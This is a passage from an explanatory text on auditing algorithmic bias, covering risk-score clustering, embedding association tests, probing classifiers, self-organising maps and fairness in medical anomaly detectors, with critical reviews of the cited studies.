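3. Split it in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance stay together.
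4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough.
5. Repeat until no cluster can be split further.

Because the three characteristics are categories, the method describes the centre of each cluster by its most common values instead of averages. It produced three clusters:

| Typical students | Number | High risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational education, living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
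| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The clustering did not use the last column. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. Holstege and colleagues used these shares to calculate an average for each cluster. All students with the same combination are in the same cluster, so the averages should be accurate apart from rounding and a few groups too small to publish.

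The 2019 data gave similar results, although by then new students in higher professional education and at university no longer qualified for the grant. The method found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were high risk and 36% had a non-European background, while in the other the figures were 17% and 14%.

### Avoiding false alarms

A method that searches for clusters with different risk rates will find some even if the differences are due to chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore formed the clusters using 80% of the students and compared the risk rates among the other 20%. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when more clusters are tested.

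Simulations with 1,000 people and five groups tested these precautions. When all the groups had the same average level of bias, testing on the data that formed the clusters showed substantial differences that disappeared in new data. The correction kept the false alarm rate within the intended 5%, which the uncorrected test exceeded, but it also made the test miss more real differences.

In the DUO data, the differences between clusters were far too large to be due to chance. They are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the clusters and the risk score used the same three characteristics. DUO's formula gave higher scores to vocational students and to those living near their parents, so a cluster of such students was almost certain to have a high average score. An auditor could have learned this by reading the formula. The method would be more useful for a model too complex to read,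 or with characteristics that the model doesn't use.

The clusters also didn't reveal that migration background was the problem. Only 41% of students in the high-risk cluster had a non-European background, and about 65% of all students with that background were in the other two clusters. If background made no difference to the risk label within a cluster, the table implies that about 28% of students with a non-European background would be labelled high risk, compared with 18% of the others. That difference is much smaller than the gap between 50% and 3%, and calculating it requires the figures from Statistics Netherlands.

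An auditor without demographic figures would have had to guess which protected groups the clusters might correspond to. A list of vocational students living near their parents could suggest a problem related to social class, age or migration. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for experts, not as proof of discrimination.

Experts would also have to decide whether the difference was justified. EU law allows indirect discrimination if the rule that causes it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. To judge that, the experts would want to know how often students in each cluster had received the grant wrongly, but that information existed for only the 3,179 students whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand.

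## Learned representations: looking for an attribute that was withheld

A clustering method assigns each person a group number. Many other systems assign each person, word or image a longer list of numbers learned from data, called a representation. The embeddings FACTER used to compare recommendations are one example. A shop might turn each customer's purchases into 50 numbers, then use those numbers in one system that recommends products and another that predicts who will cancel an account.

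The numbers in a learned representation have no fixed meaning and aren't decisions or groups, so a tester can't compare outcomes or check groups for balance as in clustering. The tester can check whether the numbers reveal a protected attribute. They may reveal it even when it was left out of the data, because other inputs can stand in for it, as they did for race in Amazon's delivery software. Developers often leave out sex or age and assume that the result is neutral, an approach known as fairness through unawareness.

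### The association test for words

Early tests examined word embeddings, which represent each word as about 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) presented the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words, such as names with pleasant or unpleasant words. It replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

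The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w,

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B,

and the effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words.

Suppose X contains two male names and Y two female names, while A contains words about careers and B words about family. The similarities here are invented:

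| Name | Average similarity to career words | Average similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Amy | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The averages of s are 0.07 for the men and −0.03 for the women, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.058, so d is 0.10/0.058, or about 1.7, out of a maximum of 2. A permutation test, like the one for hiring scores, checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

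Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 using eight names of each sex and embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. They also found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). Some associations matched real statistics. Across 50 occupations, a related measure of how strongly the occupation's name was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women among American workers in that occupation.

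The effect size depends on how cleanly the two sets separate, not on how strong the associations are. If every value of s in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.7. The result also depends on the chosen words. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm a particular stereotype but can't prove that an embedding has none.

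### Probing classifiers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a simple model trained to predict the protected attribute from the representation. The tester needs a sample of people whose attribute is known. The probe is trained on some of them and tested on the rest. If 60% of the people are women, a probe that is right 61% of the time has learned almost nothing, because always guessing "woman" would be right 60% of the time.

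Accuracy can also mislead if the probe memorises its training examples, so Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov measured compression in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). They trained the probe on growing portions of the data and tested it on the rest each time. The score measures how much the probe's predictions shorten a coded list of everyone's gender. A probe that learns quickly and predicts well gets a high score.

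They applied it to RoBERTa, a language model, after training the model to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The trained model had a compression score of 4.12, but a version with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 5.61. The biographies contain words such as "she" and "husband", and even a random transformation of the text preserves some of that information. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a stereotype.

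### Age in a map of survey answers

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, looked for withheld attributes with a self-organising map. This is a square grid of units, each of which holds a prototype, meaning a typical set of answers. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take one person's answers, x.
2. Find the unit whose prototype w is closest to x.
3. Move that prototype and those of nearby units towards x.

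The third step uses

new w = w + αh(x − w),

where α is the learning rate and h shrinks with distance from the closest unit on the grid. Suppose a person answers 6 to a question and the closest unit has 2. With the study's learning rate of 0.75, and h equal to 1 at the closest unit, its value moves to 5. A neighbouring unit moves less. Over many repetitions, neighbouring units come to represent similar people.

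SOMtime, the study's method, uses very large maps. For 4,018 people in Canada, its formula gives a grid of 441 by 441 units, or about 48 per person. Each person then gets three coordinates, two for the position of the closest unit and one for the distance between the person's answers and that unit's prototype.

Bingham and colleagues trained a separate map for each of five countries on answers to 22 World Values Survey questions about ethics and morals, withholding the respondents' ages. They also used 25 columns of American census records, leaving out age, income and capital gains. To make the task harder, they removed other columns that were strongly correlated with age or income. They used the withheld attributes again only to check the finished maps.

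For comparison, they built representations with four common methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) combines the original columns into new axes that capture as much variation as possible. UMAP and t-SNE place similar people close together. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress the data and then reconstruct them. The table shows the strength of each correlation but not its direction. The last two columns give Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders.

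| Data and withheld attribute | Most correlated input | Best axis from the other four methods | SOMtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, age | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Romania, age | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Germany, age | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| China, age | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| USA, age | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Census, age | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Census, income | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Census, capital gains | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

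Bingham and colleagues conclude that the map exposes information about age and income that the other methods obscure. However, the published p-values suggest that the last two columns measure different things. For Romania, SOMtime's correlation is 0.59, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the autoencoder's is 0.15, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸. If both used the same 3,200 people, the stronger correlation would have the smaller p-value. SOMtime's p-values for Romania, Germany, China and the USA are consistent with samples of only about 70 to 105 points each.

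The SOMtime figures for these countries therefore probably compare averages or cluster centres instead of individuals. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, which makes correlations stronger. If a coordinate has a correlation of 0.30 with age among individuals, averaging the coordinate over 50 people of each age typically raises the correlation to about 0.91. The study may therefore show that older people as a group sit in a different part of the representation, without showing that the map reveals an individual's age better than the other methods do.

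The comparison also uses one axis at a time, which understates how much the other methods retain about age. If four uncorrelated axes each have a correlation of 0.35 with age, the best combination of them has a correlation of 0.70. A probe could find that combination, but Bingham and colleagues didn't run one. They argue that a probe needs people's ages for training, while the map arranges people by age without them, so anyone who uses the map is affected whether or not they try to predict age.

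That distinction is reasonable, but less convincing for the axis they used. They report that SOMtime's figures in the comparison come only from the third coordinate, the distance to the closest prototype. This distance measures how poorly the map fits a person, and someone who uses the map to sort customers might never look at it.

In another test, an algorithm linked the centres of the age groups into a path. Every link was correct for Canada, Romania and Germany, compared with 80% of links for the USA and 60% for China. For capital gains, only 22% were correct. Bingham and colleagues treat this ordering as a stand-in for later uses of the map, but they didn't test any decisions based on it.

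### Why recoverability is not discrimination

Suppose a representation of job applicants contains two numbers, one for experience and one for sex. A probe would predict sex perfectly. If a hiring model gives the second number a weight of zero, changing that number never changes a decision. Another employer's model could use the same representation and give that number a large weight.

A probe can still set a limit on how unequal later decisions could be. Suppose half the applicants are men, and a system that uses only the representation approves 70% of men and 30% of women. Someone who guesses that every approved applicant is a man and every rejected one a woman will be right 70% of the time. The system's decisions therefore work as a probe themselves. If the best possible probe is right a share q of the time, then for any yes-or-no decision based only on the representation,

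difference in approval rates ≤ 2q − 1.

If q is 55%, the approval rates can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. If q is 90%, they could differ by up to 80 points, but they could also be equal. The limit holds only when q comes from the best possible probe, so a weak probe's failure doesn't guarantee that approval rates are similar. It also doesn't limit differences in error rates.

### Does bias inside predict bias in use?

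Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict unfair results. They trained hundreds of models to either detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. They made the word embeddings more or less biased by changing the training text or by adjusting the finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They compared each embedding's WEAT score with the gap in the model's performance between groups.

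No relationship held across all conditions. On the pronoun task, which should favour WEAT because both use common career words, the two measures rose together with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText ones. For one measure of errors in detecting English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the team adjusted finished embeddings and negative when they changed the training text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition.

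Orgad and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa's decisions fairer by changing its training data, then measured the effect inside the model. For each profession, they calculated the gap between the shares of women and men whom the model classified correctly. The bias score below is the correlation across professions between this gap and the share of women. After the first measurement, they froze the representation and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced data.

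| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Extra examples added to balance the sexes | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Examples removed to balance the sexes | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples greatly reduced the bias in the model's decisions, although gender remained nearly as easy to recover as before. Removing gendered words made gender much harder to recover but left the decisions almost as biased by this measure. A tester who relied on the probe would have wrongly ranked the second model as the less biased of the two.

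The last column shows that the probe was still useful, because most of the bias returned when the new final layer was trained on unbalanced data. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the final layer on balanced data, which also reduced the bias. The same representation can therefore lead to more or less biased decisions, depending on what the next developer builds on it.

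Across the occupation models, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in this bias score before retraining and 30% afterwards. For pronouns, it accounted for 82% of the variation in the main bias measure, compared with 25% for a version of WEAT adapted to such models. The 82% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four kinds of training data. The two that included gender-swapped copies of sentences gave low compression and low bias, while the other two gave high values of both.

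Other studies have found a stronger connection. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) changed gender bias in the input embeddings of a small language model and found that bias in its later task changed too, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same kind of measure inside and outside the task, and found that biases in pre-trained language models can carry over to tasks given through prompts. Some of the earlier negative results may therefore reflect mismatched measures.

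### A newer test with Chilean surnames

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent language models on surnames that Chileans associate with the elite. In one set of prompts, each model had to divide 100 points between high- and lower-status backgrounds for a surname. In another, it had to score applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in name.

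All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than equally unusual surnames with no elite association. The gap between elite and common surnames ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Yet the effect on decisions was close to zero for most models. In five of them, including Gemini, it passed a test for practical equivalence with a limit of a tenth of a standard deviation.

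Across models, the correlation between association strength and effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to tell whether the two are related, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The Gemini result is more informative because it shows that a model can have a strong association without using it in these decisions. The applications also contained clear evidence of each person's merits, and a model given less evidence might rely more on the name. Abdullah X measured associations through the models' answers, not their internal representations, so the study supports the distinction between having an association and using it but does not test probes directly.

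### Testing before anyone knows the use

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to focus on the application, where they can identify who is harmed and how. This is the right priority for a bank or employer that knows what decision it will use the representation for. A company that publishes a representation for others to use can't fully follow this advice, because it doesn't know what they will build.

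Bingham and colleagues recommend routinely checking any representation that feeds into decisions, using both probes and maps. Orgad and colleagues make a narrower case, based on their retraining experiment. A developer may reuse a model because earlier tests showed little bias, then bring the bias back by training a new final layer. A probe could have shown beforehand that the information was still there.

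The publisher need not always remove the attribute after such a warning. A model that predicts heart disease may need age, and erasing every trace of it would also erase useful information about health. The publisher can instead report which attributes a probe recovered, how accurately, and for which people. Developers who build a lending or hiring system on the representation then know which groups to compare when testing the system's decisions.

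## Anomaly detection in chest X-rays: unequal accuracy without training labels

A hospital that takes more chest X-rays than its doctors can read promptly may want software to pick out the abnormal ones. A classifier would need many labelled examples of every disease, including the rare ones. An unsupervised anomaly detector instead learns what healthy chests look like and flags images that don't fit. Many of these detectors are autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct them. The anomaly score of an image x is

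s(x) = ‖x − G(x)‖²,

where G(x) is the reconstruction. The training images contain no tumours, so the network should reconstruct a tumour badly and give the image a high score. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores above it.

### Why a rare group can look abnormal

Training minimises the total error over all the images, so a group with few images has little influence. Suppose each image is a single number, 20 for healthy people in group A and 30 for those in group B, and the detector can learn only one value. It learns the average, which minimises the total squared error. If 90% of the images come from A, the average is 21, so the anomaly score (the squared error) is 1 for A and 81 for B. If half come from each group, the average is 25 and both groups score 25. A real network can learn many patterns, but it still tends to learn the common ones best.

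Higher scores matter because the hospital normally uses one threshold for everyone. The table shows invented scores for eight people in each group. Within each group, every sick person scores higher than every healthy one, but B's scores are all 25 points higher than A's.

| Group | Healthy people | Sick people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| B | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 75, 85, 95, 105 |

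With a threshold of 42, the software flags all eight sick people. It also flags three of the four healthy people in group B, but none in group A. With a threshold of 67, it flags no healthy people but misses two of the four sick people in group A. Separate thresholds of 45 for group A and 70 for group B would avoid every mistake, but the hospital could use them only if it knew each patient's group.

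In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) showed the effect in simulated data. As they made one group smaller relative to the other, its scores rose and their detector flagged more of its members. But the effect depends on the type of detector. When Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) removed up to 80% of one simulated group in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, an autoencoder flagged that group more often, but local outlier factor flagged it less often. The latter method compares each point with its neighbours, so an outlier stands out less when the normal points around it are also thinly spread.

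### Changing the mix of training images

In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by training 1,560 models on three public collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals.

| Dataset | Hospital | X-rays | Patients | Attributes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,110 | 65,079 | sex, age, race |
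| CXR14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | sex, age |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 224,316 | 65,240 | sex, age |

The researchers compared men with women, patients aged up to 31 with those aged 61 or over, and white patients with Black patients. For each comparison, they set aside test images, half healthy and half diseased, with equal numbers from each group. They then built equal-sized training sets from the remaining healthy images, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points.

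The main detector was an autoencoder that reconstructs features extracted by another neural network instead of the raw pixels. The experiments showed the same pattern when repeated with a second detector.

### A measure for one shared threshold

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the example above, A and B each have a perfect AUC of 1, which hides B's false alarms. Meissen and colleagues therefore propose the subgroup AUROC:

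sAUROC(g) = ∫ TPR(FPR_g⁻¹(x)) dx, for x from 0 to 1.

At any threshold, TPR is the share of all sick people whom the software flags, and FPR_g is the share of healthy people in group g whom it flags. Group g's sAUROC is the chance that a random sick person from the whole population scores higher than a random healthy person from g. In the example, the sick person scores higher in all 32 possible pairs for A and in 29 of 32 for B, so A's sAUROC is 1 and B's is 0.91.

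The sAUROC reflects B's extra false alarms but not A's missed cases. Every group's sAUROC uses the same pool of sick people, so A gets a perfect result even though a threshold of 67 would miss half its sick members. Meissen and colleagues describe one result as showing that the detector found disease better in men than in women, but it shows only that healthy women were more likely than healthy men to score higher than a sick patient.

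Separate AUCs are still useful if a hospital can set a threshold for each group. Meissen and colleagues object that the patient's group is often unknown, and that combining sex, age and race requires many thresholds, each based on few patients. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) still uses separate AUCs to compare two age groups in a test on predicting reoffending. By that measure, the detector in the example would be perfectly fair.

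### A nearly straight line

Each group's sAUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training images. The average correlation was 0.98 for sex and 0.97 for age. It was weaker for race, at 0.68, because the result for white patients depended much less on their share.

Going from none of the training images to all of them changed the sAUROC by about 0.09 for women, 0.05 for men, 0.07 for young patients and 0.04 for old ones. (The paper gives negative slopes for women and young patients, presumably because it plots them against the share of men and old patients.)

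Because the relation is linear, a developer can train one model without a group and one with only that group, then estimate the result for any share p between them:

sAUROC(p) = (1 − p) × sAUROC(0) + p × sAUROC(1).

If women's sAUROC is 0.56 without any women in training and 0.64 with only women, it should be about 0.58 when a quarter of the training images are of women. Such estimates were off by an average of 0.006 for sex and age and 0.005 for race. Meissen and colleagues call these relations "fairness laws", a strong name for a pattern seen in two detectors and one kind of image. A developer would also need to remeasure the two end points for each new dataset.

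### Balanced data did not remove the gap

When training data had equal numbers of men and women, sAUROC was still significantly higher for men in all three datasets. In CXR14 it was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Scores were higher for old patients than for young ones in two datasets, but in MIMIC-CXR they were 0.73 for young patients and 0.63 for old ones. Race was the only attribute for which balanced training left no significant difference.

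The significance tests compare ten training runs, so they account for random variation in training better than for chance differences in which patients were tested. For sex, the agreement between three hospitals is stronger evidence than the p-values. All of these detectors are also weak compared with the chance score of 0.5.

The performance gap between men and women was smallest when women made up 70% of the training data in CheXpert, 80% in MIMIC-CXR and 100% in CXR14. If the average slopes apply to CXR14, going from a balanced training set to one with only women would raise women's sAUROC by about 0.045 and lower men's by about 0.025. The gap would shrink from 0.11 to 0.04, with more than a third of the reduction coming from worse results for men.

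Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder for a detector to learn, and simulations by Ding and colleagues support this. When they kept two groups the same size but made one more varied, all four detectors raised more false alarms in the varied group, provided that the outliers were scattered rather than clustered. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), a study of facial images, also concludes that natural differences between groups can lead to unfairness without any bias in the data.

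Another experiment used the healthy patients remaining in MIMIC-CXR without balancing the groups. The performance gap between men and women was 0.042 among young patients and 0.085 among old ones. Performance for old women was about 0.15 below that for young men, more than the 0.11 obtained by adding the separate effects of being female (among the young) and being old (among men). The detector performed better on young patients even though they were probably the smaller group, as the average age in the dataset was 60, so rarity can't fully explain the gaps.

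### Brain scans: more false alarms for men

The later study that comes closest to a replication used brain scans. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained several detectors, including the one Meissen and colleagues used, on about 3,000 scans of healthy people. They then tested the detectors on 725 other healthy people and measured the share of each brain wrongly marked as abnormal.

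Every detector marked more of the brain as anomalous in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. The most accurate detectors were among the least biased. All 725 scans came from one scanner, so differences between scanners can't explain the gaps. In the chest X-rays, women had a higher risk of false alarms than men, so a hospital can't assume that the same group will be disadvantaged in every kind of scan.

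Frotscher and colleagues didn't vary the share of each group, so they didn't test the linear relation. However, when they cut the training set to 92 scans, 3% of its full size, most detectors found lesions almost as well. Collecting more scans of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help much, but the mix of patients, which Meissen and colleagues studied, can still matter.

### The test needs labels that training doesn't

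The hospital can train the detector without knowing who has which disease, but someone must still select healthy images. Meissen and colleagues selected them using the datasets' "no finding" labels. Choosing a threshold usually requires more information. For example, Frotscher and colleagues used about 92 scans on which experts had marked the lesions.

A fairness test needs each test patient's diagnosis as well as their sex, age and race. A hospital needs people it knows are healthy to compare false alarms, and people it knows are sick to compare missed diseases. If the false alarm rate is actually 10% in one group and 15% in another, the hospital needs roughly 680 healthy people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A hospital that doesn't record race also has the problem the Dutch auditors faced with migration background.

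Healthy volunteers, like those in the brain study, make false alarms easier to compare. Missed diseases are harder to find if doctors read only the flagged images, so they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

The rate of these missed cases can differ greatly between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a different kind of model, one that links images to text, on 39,053 labelled chest X-rays. The model's miss rate differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules, but only 102 images showed them, so chance could move that figure by about ten points. For anomaly detectors, *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) compares recall, the share of true anomalies that the detector finds in each group. Comparing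 recall would reveal the missed patients in group A, which sAUROC doesn't.

### FairOD: equal flag rates without diagnoses

Shekhar and colleagues propose a criterion that needs no diagnoses. Their detector, FairOD, aims to flag the same share of each group, which is demographic parity applied to flags. It is an autoencoder that minimises

L = αR + (1 − α)C + γF.

R is the reconstruction error, and C is the size of the correlation between anomaly scores and group membership. F penalises departures from an ordinary autoencoder's ranking within each group. The weights α and γ set the balance between these terms. Without F, the detector could flag the right people in one group and random people in the other, which Shekhar and colleagues call "lazy". F prevents this only if the ordinary autoencoder ranks each group well. FairOD uses group membership during training but doesn't need it to score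 new cases.

The table shows the share of the larger and smaller group that each detector flagged in three of their datasets.

| Dataset and smaller group | Ordinary autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, African American dialect | 3.7% and 10.2% | 4.9% and 5.3% |
| Census records, women | 3.6% and 4.3% | 5.0% and 5.1% |
| Credit card clients, aged 25 or under | 4.5% and 6.4% | 4.7% and 6.6% |

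FairOD nearly equalised the flag rates for tweets and census records but hardly changed the gap for credit card clients, although Shekhar and colleagues say it achieves parity consistently across datasets. Equal flag rates also reveal little about accuracy. In the tweet data, where the task was to find abusive tweets, FairOD's AUC was only 0.57 in both groups, not much better than guessing.

Equal flag rates are a misleading test of fairness when disease rates differ. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older patients and 50 of 1,000 younger ones are sick. A perfect detector would flag only those 250 people, but it would fail the test because it flags 20% of the older group and 5% of the younger. To pass with the same number of flags, it would have to flag 125 people in each group, missing at least 75 sick older patients and flagging at least 75 healthy younger ones.

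Shekhar and colleagues sampled the real datasets so that 5% of each group were true outliers, so their experiments don't show this problem. Ding and colleagues created unequal outlier rates by removing outliers from one simulated group. All four detectors, including FairOD, then flagged that group at more than its true outlier rate, and a smaller share of its flags were correct.

For such cases, Ding and colleagues divide the ratio of the flag rates by the ratio of the true rates. The perfect detector in the example scores 4/4 = 1, and the one with equal flag rates scores 1/4. But to calculate the true rates, the hospital needs diagnoses, including for patients the detector didn't flag.

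A newer detector may avoid part of this problem. *Fairness-Aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* (Xiao, Tang and Fan, 2025) trains a network on normal data to map every group to the same simple distribution. If this also holds for new healthy patients, any threshold will produce the same false alarm rate in each group, whatever the disease rates. The detector could still miss more disease in one group than in another, and checking for this requires diagnoses. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness with both balanced and unbalanced groups.

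### How reliable are the diagnoses?

The labels in all three chest X-ray datasets came from software that read the radiologists' reports. Meissen and colleagues warn that such software makes many errors, especially for the oldest patients, and that the reports may reflect the radiologists' biases. They also couldn't find out how the datasets' creators assigned sex and race.

Wrong labels can make a detector's error rates seem to differ between groups when they don't. Suppose a detector flags 10% of healthy patients and 80% of sick patients in every age group. If 10% of the old patients labelled healthy are actually sick, the measured false alarm rate for old patients will be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. If the labels for young patients are correct, their rate will be 10%, and the detector will seem biased against old patients.

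Errors of this kind may explain part of the gap between young and old patients in MIMIC-CXR. They are less likely to explain the results for the other two datasets, where the detector performed better on old patients despite the same kind of labels. Mislabelled images can also end up in the training set, and the detector then learns to treat some signs of disease as normal. To find out how much this matters, a hospital can ask radiologists to reread a random sample of images from each group, without showing them the original label or the detector's score.
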